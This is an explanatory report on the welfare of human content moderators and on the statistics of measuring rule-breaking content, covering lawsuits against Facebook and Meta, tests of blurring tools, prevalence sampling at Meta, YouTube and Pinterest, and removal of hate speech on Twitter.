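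The survey had no comparison group, such as call-center workers of the same age and pay. Half of those who had moved from customer support to reviewing said their wellbeing had improved, so for some people, reviewing at this company was no worse than customer support. The survey also missed people who had already quit, who may well include those worst affected.

Jobs with similar exposure offer a rough comparison. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* cites a 13% rate of PTSD among Canadian lawyers over eight months, and a study in which 25% of American investigators of online crimes against children reported high secondary traumatic stress. Unlike reviewers, these lawyers and investigators often have some direct contact with victims or offenders, but they probably see fewer cases a day.

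### The lawsuits in California and Kenya

Selena Scola reviewed Facebook posts in California for about a year as an employee of a contractor, Pro Unlimited. She developed PTSD, according to her complaint, and in September 2018 she sued Facebook for failing to provide a safe workplace. Facebook agreed in May 2020 to pay $52 million to settle the case, which had become a class action for reviewers in four states. It admitted no wrongdoing, NPR (2020) reported.

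BBC's *Facebook to pay $52m to content moderators over PTSD* counted 11,250 eligible reviewers. By the settlement's final approval in July 2021 there were more than 14,000, according to PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021), a statement from the reviewers' lawyers. Everyone in the class would get at least $1,000. People diagnosed with a condition caused by the work would get more for treatment and could claim damages of up to $50,000, if the fund had enough money. The fund couldn't have paid many claims of that size, since $52 million divided among 14,000 people is about $3,700 each, before any legal fees.

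Lawyers for one side expected about half of the class to qualify for more than the minimum payment, Law&Crime reported. This was a forecast of claims, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that half of Facebook's reviewers had a mental illness. Because the parties settled, no court weighed the medical evidence. Facebook chose to pay $52 million and change its tools rather than go to trial. In another case, which Spence and DeMarco mention, a Spanish court ruled that the work had caused a reviewer's mental illness.

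The Kenyan evidence is more detailed. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) describes medical reports that lawyers filed in a Nairobi court in December 2024. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 of the 185 former reviewers who were suing Meta and Sama. He classed 81% of them, or about 117 people, as having severe PTSD. The reviewers had seen murders, suicides and child abuse every day at work. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication, Odongo reports, and four had developed a fear of clustered holes after seeing decomposing bodies. In an affidavit quoted in *PTSD, depression and anxiety* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre), Kanyanya said many were still "in a precarious emotional state" about a year after leaving the work.

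These reports are strong evidence that many people from one site were very ill. They don't establish the rate of illness among all reviewers, even at that site. The 144 had joined a lawsuit and then volunteered for assessment, and people without symptoms had less reason to do either. If all 41 claimants whom Kanyanya didn't assess were healthy, the rate among the claimants would still be 63%. But the claimants were only some of the reviewers, since Sama had 260 in Nairobi when it closed the operation in 2023 and others had left before then.

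Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause of the reviewers' condition. But he assessed them after they had lost their jobs, and there was no earlier assessment for comparison. Unemployment could have worsened their condition, but it seems unlikely to explain flashbacks to particular Facebook videos.

The courts have yet to rule on whether Meta is responsible for the welfare of reviewers it never formally employed. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya* records that Meta lost an appeal in September 2024 against decisions that it can face such suits in Kenya. In a related case brought by another former reviewer, the court postponed a ruling in February 2026. Almost 190 former reviewers are now claiming 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026)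 reports that a human rights group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November 2026.

### Blurring, greyscale and muted sound

Under the Scola settlement, Facebook agreed to mute audio by default and show videos in black and white. Silicon Republic's *Facebook reaches $52m settlement with content moderators over PTSD claim* says these settings were due to reach 80% of Facebook's reviewers by the end of 2020 and the rest a year later.

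Google had already tested similar changes on working reviewers. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, had them review unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. The 76 reviewers who switched to greyscale reported more positive feelings afterward and could still flag the most violent images effectively. The 37 who switched to blurred images found the blur irritating and reported fewer positive feelings. Neither change reduced negative feelings, though the groups may have been too small to show a modest effect.

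Das and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when they control the blurring of images. Online workers sorted images into categories such as nudity, graphic violence and safe content, using one of six designs. The table shows how their accuracy differed from that of a group that saw unblurred images.

| Design | Difference in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 |
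| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 |
| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | −4.5 |
| Strong blur, click to reveal a small area | −1.6 |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal a small area | +0.4 |

Only the fixed blurs reduced accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The adjustable designs added little or no time, and people with the slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw unblurred images. If professional reviewers behave like these workers, a platform could offer an adjustable blur while losing almost no accuracy.

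Blurring only the disturbing part of an image may also help. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), partial blurring reduced negative feelings by about 26% on average, and 103 of 107 participants could still interpret the image. They relied mainly on the parts that remained clear, which is a problem if the violation is in the blurred part. For example, a reviewer may need to see a wound to tell whether it is real or a film prop.

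The largest recent tests are less encouraging. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 online workers to see unaltered, greyscale or blurred images, most of them disturbing. Anxiety and negative feelings rose about equally in all three groups. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily. Neither greyscale nor blur reduced these intrusive memories. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which might explain the result.

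A second test let 365 people choose a format. Seventy percent chose ordinary images, and half of those gave accuracy as a reason. Most of those who chose greyscale or blur said it had softened the images, but their mood and anxiety worsened as much as everyone else's. Participants may report the benefit they expect, which could have skewed earlier studies in which the same people saw both versions.

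Lewitzka and colleagues found no meaningful loss of accuracy with either format, but their measure could hardly have detected one. They chose levels of blur that left the images recognizable, and they excluded anyone who misjudged more than three of the 14 clear violations used to calculate accuracy. Das and colleagues' results are better evidence on accuracy.

The tests also gave participants different amounts of control. Lewitzka's participants made at most one choice for the whole session, while Das's could adjust each image. Few people in the newer tests had any experience of moderation, and the session took about 35 minutes. As far as the published work shows, nobody has run a long randomized trial of adjustable blur with professional reviewers. The tools are worth offering because they are cheap, but until there is such a trial, a company shouldn't treat them as proof that its reviewers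 are safe.

Even less evidence supports muting sound, because most trials have used still images. Muting may spare reviewers the screams in a violent video, but it also hides spoken threats and slurs, so reviewers have to turn the sound back on or read a transcript when the words matter.

For video, *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* compared six techniques and found that two significantly reduced negative emotions: turning the footage into a cartoon and interspersing it with positive videos. But *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which reviewers saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress.

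### Exposure limits and rotation

A limit on disturbing posts directly reduces each reviewer's exposure, but it also greatly reduces capacity. To halve the 240 violations in the earlier example, a platform could give each reviewer 400 posts from the risky queue and 400 easy ones. It would then need twice as many reviewers for the same risky queue. The other half of their time would still be useful if there were enough worthwhile easy work, such as checking random samples.

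Rotation spreads the same exposure over more people. Suppose a team of 100 has enough graphic material to occupy 20 of them full time. If everyone takes it one day in five, nobody sees it daily, but 100 people are exposed instead of 20. Spence and DeMarco found that reviewers with weekly or monthly exposure were no more distressed than those who rarely saw such content. This suggests rotation might help, though their survey didn't test it. All 100 would also need training in the rules on graphic content, and each would get less practice. A small language team, such as Meta's 23 Danish reviewers, may have hardly anyone to rotate with.

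Breaks are simpler, but they also require spare staff. The Texas team in Facebook's queue simulations was busy for 96.4% of its available time, which leaves about 17 free minutes in an eight-hour shift. If the team took longer breaks than that out of its review time, its backlog would grow indefinitely. A company that promises reviewers time to recover therefore has to hire more of them or accept that some posts will go unread.

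### Counseling and peer support

The Scola settlement gave reviewers of graphic content weekly one-to-one sessions with licensed professionals, and access to a counselor within 24 hours in a crisis, according to The Week's *Facebook reaches 'landmark' settlement with moderators who may have developed PTSD*. An hour a week would take 2.5% of a 40-hour job, which is worthwhile if the sessions work.

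The evidence that wellbeing services help reviewers is weak. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, reviewers who used them had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but not significantly less general distress. The earlier surveys found no significant benefit on either measure. Counseling may still help, because distressed people are more likely to seek it, which would hide a benefit in any survey that compares users with everybody else. Sixty-one percent of the reviewers in the newer survey said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health.

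Trust seems to matter a great deal. Reviewers who worried about confidentiality had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing, whether or not they used the service. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a review of earlier research, reports that some reviewers stay away because they fear traumatizing the counselor, and others because they would rather leave the subject at work. The review also cites a survey in which talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using mental health services was not. Colleagues already know what the job involves, and talking to them takes little more than time away from the queue. But less distressed people may just be more sociable, so this finding needs a trial too.

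TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has published a longer study of its own program. Savio and colleagues, who all work there, followed 311 reviewers who mainly handled highly graphic material. During paid time, trained coaches and licensed professionals taught them ways to cope with stress, and attendance was 80 to 90%. On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0.

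The stable scores don't all come from the same people, because only 131 of the 311 were in the last round. Some had left, some hadn't worked there long enough, and others may have declined to answer. Based on the published averages, the missing 180 started with a secondary stress score of about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for the 131 who remained. The difference is small, but it makes the final average look better than it would have with everyone included. Among the 131 alone, the score rose by one point. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological suitability, and the study had no group without the program, so it can't show how much the sessions helped.

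### What companies promise and what workers report

Meta told CNN that it takes support for reviewers seriously. Its contracts with outsourcing companies set expectations for counseling, training and fair pay, and reviewers can set their tool to blur graphic content or show it in black and white. The former reviewers in Nairobi say that there was little professional counseling, that supervisors called people into the office when they asked for sick leave, and that activity was logged to the minute. Sama didn't answer CNN's or Odongo's questions.

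Both accounts could be accurate. A contract can require counseling that the contractor provides badly, and a blur setting is of little use to someone who has 50 seconds to decide and will lose points for a mistake. Lewitzka and colleagues cite a survey in which reviewers' access to such tools varied, and interviews in which reviewers said the tools made it harder to work accurately. The improvements in the Scola settlement apply only to reviewers in the United States. Outsiders could better judge Meta's promises if the company published how many hours of counseling reviewers received at each contractor and how many people left.

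### Effects on the quality of review

Strain probably makes review worse as well as harming reviewers, but researchers have done little to measure its effect on their work. The best-measured effect is that fixed blur, a remedy for strain, clearly reduces accuracy. The Kenyan claimants say that the 50-second target made mistakes more likely. This is plausible, but the court records contain no error rates to support it.

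The training time lost to turnover is easy to estimate. Meta's initial training takes 80 hours, enough time for 8,000 decisions at 100 an hour. A full-time reviewer makes about 176,000 decisions a year at that pace, so initial training takes 4.5% as much time as reviewing if reviewers stay for one year, and 2.3% if they stay for two. Experience is harder to replace. When a Slovak reviewer quits, the company loses her knowledge of the current insults and the exceptions to 20 rules. How many reviewers quit because of strain is unknown. Even the TaskUs study, which had access to the company's own staff, couldn't distinguish reviewers who had left from those who had skipped the survey.

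Distress could also change decisions directly. Some reviewers in earlier research described becoming desensitized and detached, and a person who has seen hundreds of beatings may start to rate an ordinary one as mild. Others might become overcautious and remove too much. No published study appears to have compared the error rates of distressed reviewers and their colleagues. Platforms could make this comparison without showing anyone extra posts, because they already audit samples of each reviewer's decisions and know which queues each has worked on. They would have to keep the health data away from managers, or reviewers would have good reason to hide their symptoms.

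## Estimating what nobody reviewed

Flags, reports and appeals all concern posts that users or software have detected, so a platform can't use them to count the violations that everyone missed. It has to have reviewers check a random sample of what people see, including unflagged posts. This gives an estimate of how common violations are, but doesn't identify the ones outside the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The system's estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

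### Why prevalence counts views

Platforms usually express the result as prevalence:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking posts ÷ views of all posts

Suppose a site has 1,000 posts with a million views in total, and ten of the posts break a rule. Nine of them have ten views each, and the tenth has 50,000. Only 1% of the posts break the rule, but prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, is about 5%. If the platform had caught the tenth post before anyone saw it, prevalence would have been about 0.01%, even though the other nine would still be up.

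Facebook compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post does harm when people see it, so a post with a million views should be a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one view.

Facebook lists four reasons why people see violations. The platform may find a post only after people have viewed it, leave the post up while it waits for review, wrongly decide that it's harmless, or never find it. Prevalence combines all four, so it can't show whether violations were removed slowly or not at all.

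Prevalence also doesn't show how many people were affected. If 1,000 people each view 200 posts a day and prevalence is 0.1%, they see 200 violations a day in total. Those could be 200 people seeing one each or two people seeing 100 each. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of users who saw at least one violation, but this requires sampling users as well as views.

### How large the sample has to be

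For a simple random sample, the number of views needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *h*²

Here *p* is the prevalence, *h* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a margin of 0.01 percentage points, *n* is about 384,000 views. Such a sample would contain about 384 violations, give or take 38. Halving the margin would require four times as many views, about 1.5 million.

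Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) says that at least two people label every sampled item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Two labels for each of 384,000 views make 768,000 decisions, or 960 days of work at 800 decisions a day. That would occupy 17 or 18 full-time reviewers for a quarter. A company with more than 12,000 reviewers can easily spare that many for one worldwide estimate.

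Separate estimates for each language require much more reviewing, because the sample needed for a given precision hardly depends on how many posts there are. An equally precise figure for Danish would also require reviewing 384,000 views, which would occupy about three-quarters of Meta's 23 Danish reviewers. If Meta instead used only the Danish views in its worldwide sample, and Danish made up 1% of all views, it would have just 3,840 views and a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Meta's samples include several languages, but not all, and are drawn from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views.

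Daily estimates are difficult for the same reason. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook could get only about 1,000 new labels per policy a day. In a random sample of that size, a violation with a prevalence of 0.1% would appear once on average, and the estimate's margin of error would be 0.2 percentage points. Facebook therefore combined up to 30 days of labels. Averaging over a longer period might hide a sharp rise.

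### Sampling risky views more heavily

A platform can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. YouTube sorts views into five groups by the score its software gives the video, with one group for videos that have no score yet. Reviewers check a random sample from each group. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) illustrates the method with an invented population and a sample of 4,000 views, about the number YouTube checks each day. The last column of the table is calculated from Barnett's figures.

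| Group | Share of all views | Share that break the rules | Views sampled | Violations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100% | 0.20% | 4,000 | 24.4 |

About 0.61% of the sampled views break the rules, three times the true rate, because the sample contains so many risky videos. To correct for this, YouTube multiplies each group's rate by the group's share of all views and adds up the results, which gives 0.20%. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to be as precise.

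The lowest-risk group still causes over half of the remaining uncertainty, because it accounts for a fifth of all violating views but only about one of the 24 violations in the sample. If reviewers found two there instead of one, the day's estimate would rise by nearly 0.04 points. The software rated these violations lowest-risk, so a platform that skipped this group to save labels would learn nothing about its software's worst mistakes.

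Pinterest sets each post's chance of selection roughly in proportion to its views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant in the formula gives even posts with a score near zero some chance. The estimate then divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection, so a post that was 20 times as likely to be picked counts for a twentieth as much per view. Dobi and colleagues report that, for the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

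The gain in precision is smaller than that, because a low-scoring violation that gets into the sample counts so heavily that a single one can noticeably shift a day's estimate. If the software gets worse at spotting violations, the margin of error widens, but the estimate is still correct on average.

### When the sample contains no violations

Some violations are so rare that a sample may not include any. This doesn't prove that there are none on the platform, but it does put a limit on how common they can be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random views are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is below

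3 ÷ *n*

By the statistical rule of three, finding no cases of a harm in 1,000 views shows that its rate is below 0.3%, and finding none in 30,000 shows that it is below 0.01%. To show that a harm makes up less than one view in a million, reviewers would have to check 3 million views without finding any cases. If they found one, they would need to check about 4.7 million. Having two people label each of 3 million views would take 34 years of full-time work.

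Torabi and colleagues worked on policies that only one item in 10,000 to 100,000 violated. They count items instead of views, but the statistics are the same. At the lower rate, even a random sample of 30,000 items would contain no violations about three-quarters of the time. Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate a margin of error, fails on such a sample. It repeatedly draws new samples from the labeled items to see how much the estimate varies, but if none of those items is a violation, every estimate is zero, and so is the upper limit.

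Their alternative sorts items into groups by the software's score and assumes at the start that reviewers have already seen one violation and one harmless item, divided among the groups. This assumption keeps the estimate above zero, and real labels soon outweigh it where there are many. In their tests, the method's upper limits were reliable much more often than those from bootstrapping, and Facebook adopted it.

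For the last quarter of 2021, Meta reported that "at most 0.05%" of Facebook views were of terrorist propaganda, and it gave the same limit for suicide and self-injury, drug sales and firearm sales. Under the rule of three, a sample of 6,000 views with no violations would be enough to support that limit. The limit allows up to 500 violating views per million, so a platform could report it for years while the real rate rose tenfold from a low level.

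### How labeling mistakes distort rare rates

All these calculations assume that the reviewers label every sampled view correctly. When violations are rare, even a few mistakes by very good reviewers can make the estimate badly wrong.

Two numbers describe their accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of rule-breaking views that they recognize, and specificity is the share of harmless views that they correctly label as harmless. The apparent rate is the share of views they label as violations, some of them wrongly:

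apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies the correction to an apparent prevalence of 0.20%, with a sensitivity of 80%.

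| Specificity | Harmless views wrongly labeled, per 10,000 | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.25% |
| 99.95% | 5 | 0.19% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.13% |
| 99.8% | 20 | 0% |

In the last row, reviewers would report a prevalence of 0.20% on a site with no violations. Specificity matters so much because nearly all the sampled views are harmless. Raising it from 99.9% to 99.95% moves the corrected figure from 0.13% to 0.19%. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90%, with specificity at 99.95%, moves the figure only from 0.19% to 0.17%.

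As in ordinary review, adding reviewers corrects random mistakes but not shared ones. If each reviewer mislabels 0.5% of harmless views at random, a majority of three will mislabel only 0.0075%. If they all misread the same instruction, the error stays at 0.5% and makes up most of the estimate.

To use the correction, a platform has to know its reviewers' specificity very precisely. Measuring an error rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 192,000 views that experts had already confirmed were harmless. Smaller tests work only for more common things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used an AI classifier to find similar pairs across reviews of scientific papers. The classifier got three wrong out of 94 test pairs that were not similar, an error rate of 3.2%. The researchers therefore had to treat any apparent rate below 3.2% as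 zero, and almost everything that social platforms measure is far less common than that.

The correction is also useless if the labeler finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with an AI agent in which an AI judge flagged no defects but people confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was still zero or less.

### Changes in Meta's measured prevalence

Changes in labeling have affected Meta's prevalence figures. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and changes to reviewers' work, which affected how they labeled the samples. It gave the same main reason for several increases in the previous quarter, including increases in nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram.

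This explanation is plausible because a small change in labeling could produce the rise. If reviewers labeled three or four more views in every 10,000 as nudity, measured prevalence would go up by that much even if users saw the same pictures as before. The training may have taught reviewers to recognize violations they used to miss, which would mean the older figures were too low, or it may have made them stricter about harmless pictures, which would mean the newer figures are too high. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing the reviewers' error rates.

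In March 2026, Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Its report for the first half of 2026 found little change for most rules, with these exceptions:

| Content | October–December 2025 | April–June 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
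| Violent and graphic content on Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |
| Violent and graphic content on Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Events in the world |

The fall in nudity on Facebook may well be real, but if AI helped label the new samples, some of the fall could come from labeling three fewer views in 10,000 as nudity. Meta could settle this by labeling the same sample with both the old and new methods and publishing both results. Pinterest makes a similar comparison when it changes the model whose scores guide its sampling.

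Pinterest uses an AI model to label its samples, which costs about 95% less than human review and takes less than a day instead of days or weeks. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5 to 6.5% in the prevalence of a violation from one week to the next. Samples large enough for separate estimates in small languages would also be affordable, if the model is accurate enough in those languages.

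The model that labels the samples may miss the same violations as the software that removes posts, so prevalence would look lowest where enforcement was failing. Pinterest uses a separate model for labeling and has people check a random part of each day's sample. In its tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, but overall accuracy isn't very informative when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a model that labeled every post harmless would be right 99.9% of the time. Dobi and colleagues describe the standard correction for the model's errors but prefer to publish the uncorrected prevalence and monitor the error rates separately.

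### One removal in ten, or one post in a thousand

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates wrongful removals by sampling posts it has removed and having people label them again. Small labeling errors matter much less here because harmless posts no longer outnumber violations by hundreds to one. By this estimate, around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in mid-2026, so about one in 11 or 12 was a mistake.

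Meta's two error rates for the third quarter of 2025 measure the same mistakes, as a share of removals (one in ten) and as a share of all content (less than 0.1%). Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* gives the company's counts of wrongful removals, from which both rates can be reconstructed.

| | Facebook | Instagram | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 36.5 million | 16.2 million | 52.7 million |
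| Precision | 90% | 87% | 89% |
| All removals, implied by the rows above | 365 million | 125 million | 490 million |

Dividing 52.7 million by 490 million gives 11%, a useful figure for someone deciding whether to appeal the removal of their post. Dividing it instead by the 200 billion or more items that people produced that quarter gives at most 0.026%, which is closer to the risk that any one new post will be wrongly removed.

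The overall precision also hides large differences between rules, because spam makes up so much of the total. Suppose a platform removes 300 million items as spam with 95% precision, and 8 million for violence and incitement with 60% precision. Its overall precision is 94%. Applying that average to violence and incitement would give an estimate of about 470,000 wrongful removals, when the true number is 3.2 million. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says the company avoids this mistake by estimating wrongful removals separately for each kind of harm and adding them up. If Meta also published the precision for each kind of harm, users could see which rules it enforces badly.

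### The proactive rate

Platforms also like to publish the proactive rate, which is the share of the content they acted on that they found before a user reported it, and it is often very high. Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them itself, according to The New Indian Express's *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

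Meta's 97% rate covers only content that the company acted on, so it doesn't measure the share of such material that Meta caught. Suppose 10,000 posts break a rule. Software finds 970 of them, users report another 30, and the platform removes all 1,000. Its proactive rate is 97%, but 9,000 violations are still up. The rate would still be 97% if another 90,000 violations had gone undetected.

A platform could raise its proactive rate to 100% by ignoring every user report. Meta's counting rules can also push the rate up. If someone reports a whole page and a reviewer then finds a violating post on it, Meta counts that post as found proactively unless someone had reported the post itself.

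Rosen (2021), writing as Meta's head of integrity in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, acknowledged the main limitation of the proactive rate, which is that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97% since Meta began publishing it. This is good evidence that Meta had come to rely much less on users to find the hate speech it removed, which spared some of them from seeing and reporting it. To measure how much hate speech remained, Rosen pointed to prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to about 0.05%.

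A falling proactive rate is just as easy to misread. Social Media Today reported a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying during 2025, after the company limited its automated searches for lesser violations, and concluded that users were seeing more bullying. They may have been, but the proactive rate doesn't measure how much bullying users see.

People expect the proactive rate to measure recall, the share of violating posts that a platform removes. Estimating recall requires a random sample of the posts the platform left up, with each post equally likely to be chosen regardless of its views. Suppose a platform correctly removed 400,000 posts in a month and left up a billion, and reviewers found 60 violations in a random sample of 100,000 posts that were left up. About 600,000 violations would still be up, so recall would be about 40%. Allowing for sampling error, it would be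 between 35% and 47%, even if the platform truthfully reported a proactive rate of 97%.

### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube publishes a measure like prevalence, which it calls the violative view rate. It combines violations of all YouTube's rules except those on spam, whereas Meta reports each rule separately. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the rate as 0.63–0.72% for the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08–0.09% for the last quarter of 2024, a fall of almost 90%.

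Better enforcement probably explains much of this, but not necessarily all. The rate halved between the second and third quarters of 2021, from about 0.20% to 0.10%, after barely moving for a year and a half. Such a sudden drop could come from a change in the rules or the method as easily as from better enforcement, and Google's table doesn't give a reason. Rule changes can also raise the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase after the company tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025. Videos that had been acceptable became violations, so the rate could rise without any change in what people watched.

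Ranking YouTube against Facebook using these figures would be a mistake because the companies have different rules and define views differently. YouTube counts a view when somebody watches a video for any length of time, while a Facebook view may be only a glance at a post in a feed.

### What outside auditors checked

Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's review of the violative view rate. Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the sampling method sound. He tested dividing the scored videos into eight groups instead of four, which reduced the standard deviation only from 0.054 to 0.052 points. He also suggested that YouTube check whether data from the past 30 days would be better than data from the past 90 for deciding how many views to sample from each group.

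Barnett didn't have access to YouTube's underlying data, and he didn't evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions. He thought mistakes were unlikely to be common, because reviewers could consult experienced colleagues and YouTube audited their work. But when the violative view rate is 0.18%, even uncommon mistakes are enough to distort it. His report's conclusion also mistakenly gives the rate as about 0.01%, which is the margin of error in his table.

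Meta has had two outside assessments. In 2019, a group of academics found its measures reasonable and its system for auditing reviewers well designed, if Facebook carried it out as described. Plumb (2019) reports in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group also recommended publishing the accuracy of Facebook's enforcement and the prevalence of some violations by region. Facebook considered a few of the group's 15 recommendations unfeasible. Meta did not publish worldwide precision figures until December 2025.

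The accounting firm EY then examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. Sarang introduced the audit in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* with the principle that "no company should grade its own homework". EY had access to Meta's data and dozens of its employees, and concluded that the company had calculated its figures fairly and controlled the process effectively. But EY expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had labeled content correctly. If reviewers had labeled one in every 1,000 harmless views as a violation, the calculation could have passed the audit and still overstated prevalence several times over.

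A more useful audit would have outside experts label some of the same views without knowing Meta's answers. If the experts agreed that 6,000 views were harmless and Meta's reviewers had labeled them all harmless too, the rule of three would put the reviewers' false-alarm rate below 0.05%. Labeling that many views is manageable, but Meta would have to give outsiders access to posts that may be private.

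Outsiders can also draw their own samples, as Tonneau and colleagues did on Twitter. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) estimates the prevalence of misinformation on six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its results were similar to those of an earlier round, which Science Feedback takes as evidence that it is measuring something real about the platforms. The similarity makes chance an unlikely explanation, but fact-checkers who were too strict in both rounds would also have produced consistent figures.

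## Deciding how many reviewers to employ

A platform can tell from a random sample how many violations it misses, but not how many more it would catch with another hundred reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much hate speech disappeared from Twitter, then simulated how much less of it people would have seen with more reviewers.

### What Twitter removed

The study used a record of all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, captured about ten minutes after posting. The researchers chose eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English. They drew 30,000 original tweets at random from each of these 12 groups, plus another 15,000 weighted toward tweets with high engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes) in the first ten minutes. Three native speakers labeled each of the 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's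 own policy, which banned attacks on groups such as religions or nationalities but allowed ordinary insults. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still there.

The random samples in the eight languages contained 706 hateful tweets, of which only 144, about 20%, were no longer online. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 61 of these. The other 83 had been deleted individually, and the data don't show whether Twitter or the author deleted them, so Twitter removed between 9% and 20% of the hateful tweets. Even the suspensions may have had little to do with hate speech, since Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of other users.

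Twitter could evidently enforce some of its other rules much better, and on a large scale. In the same samples, 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content had disappeared. After adjusting for language and for features of the tweet and its author, scams were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral tweets to disappear, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hateful tweets, the difference was 0.2 points. Scams often come from automated accounts, which are easier to spot, but the gap for scams was still 27.5 points when the researchers also controlled for signs of automation.

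More severe tweets weren't measurably more likely to be removed. Of the 60 tweets that called for or threatened violence, 12 were gone, the same 20% as for hateful tweets in general. With so few violent tweets, the test would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 15 percentage points. Popular hateful tweets weren't more likely to disappear either. In the eight languages, they were if anything slightly less likely to, although the samples from the four countries didn't clearly confirm this.

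Tonneau and colleagues cite two earlier estimates, both lower. One found that 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 were no longer online after a month. The other, from leaked documents, was that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021. The newer figure for English is 26%, but this doesn't show that Twitter improved. It is based on only 58 tweets, and it covers five months instead of one, which gave users more time to delete their tweets and Twitter more time to suspend their accounts for other reasons. The Facebook estimate is compatible with the proactive rate of over 97% that the company reported for hate speech that year.

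### Software that sorts better than it decides

To see whether software could have removed the rest on its own, the researchers tested the most popular free classifiers and Perspective, a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is, and used the best one for each language. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The most common harmless tweets among the top scores were rude ones that didn't attack a protected group. Others quoted hate speech to criticize or report it.

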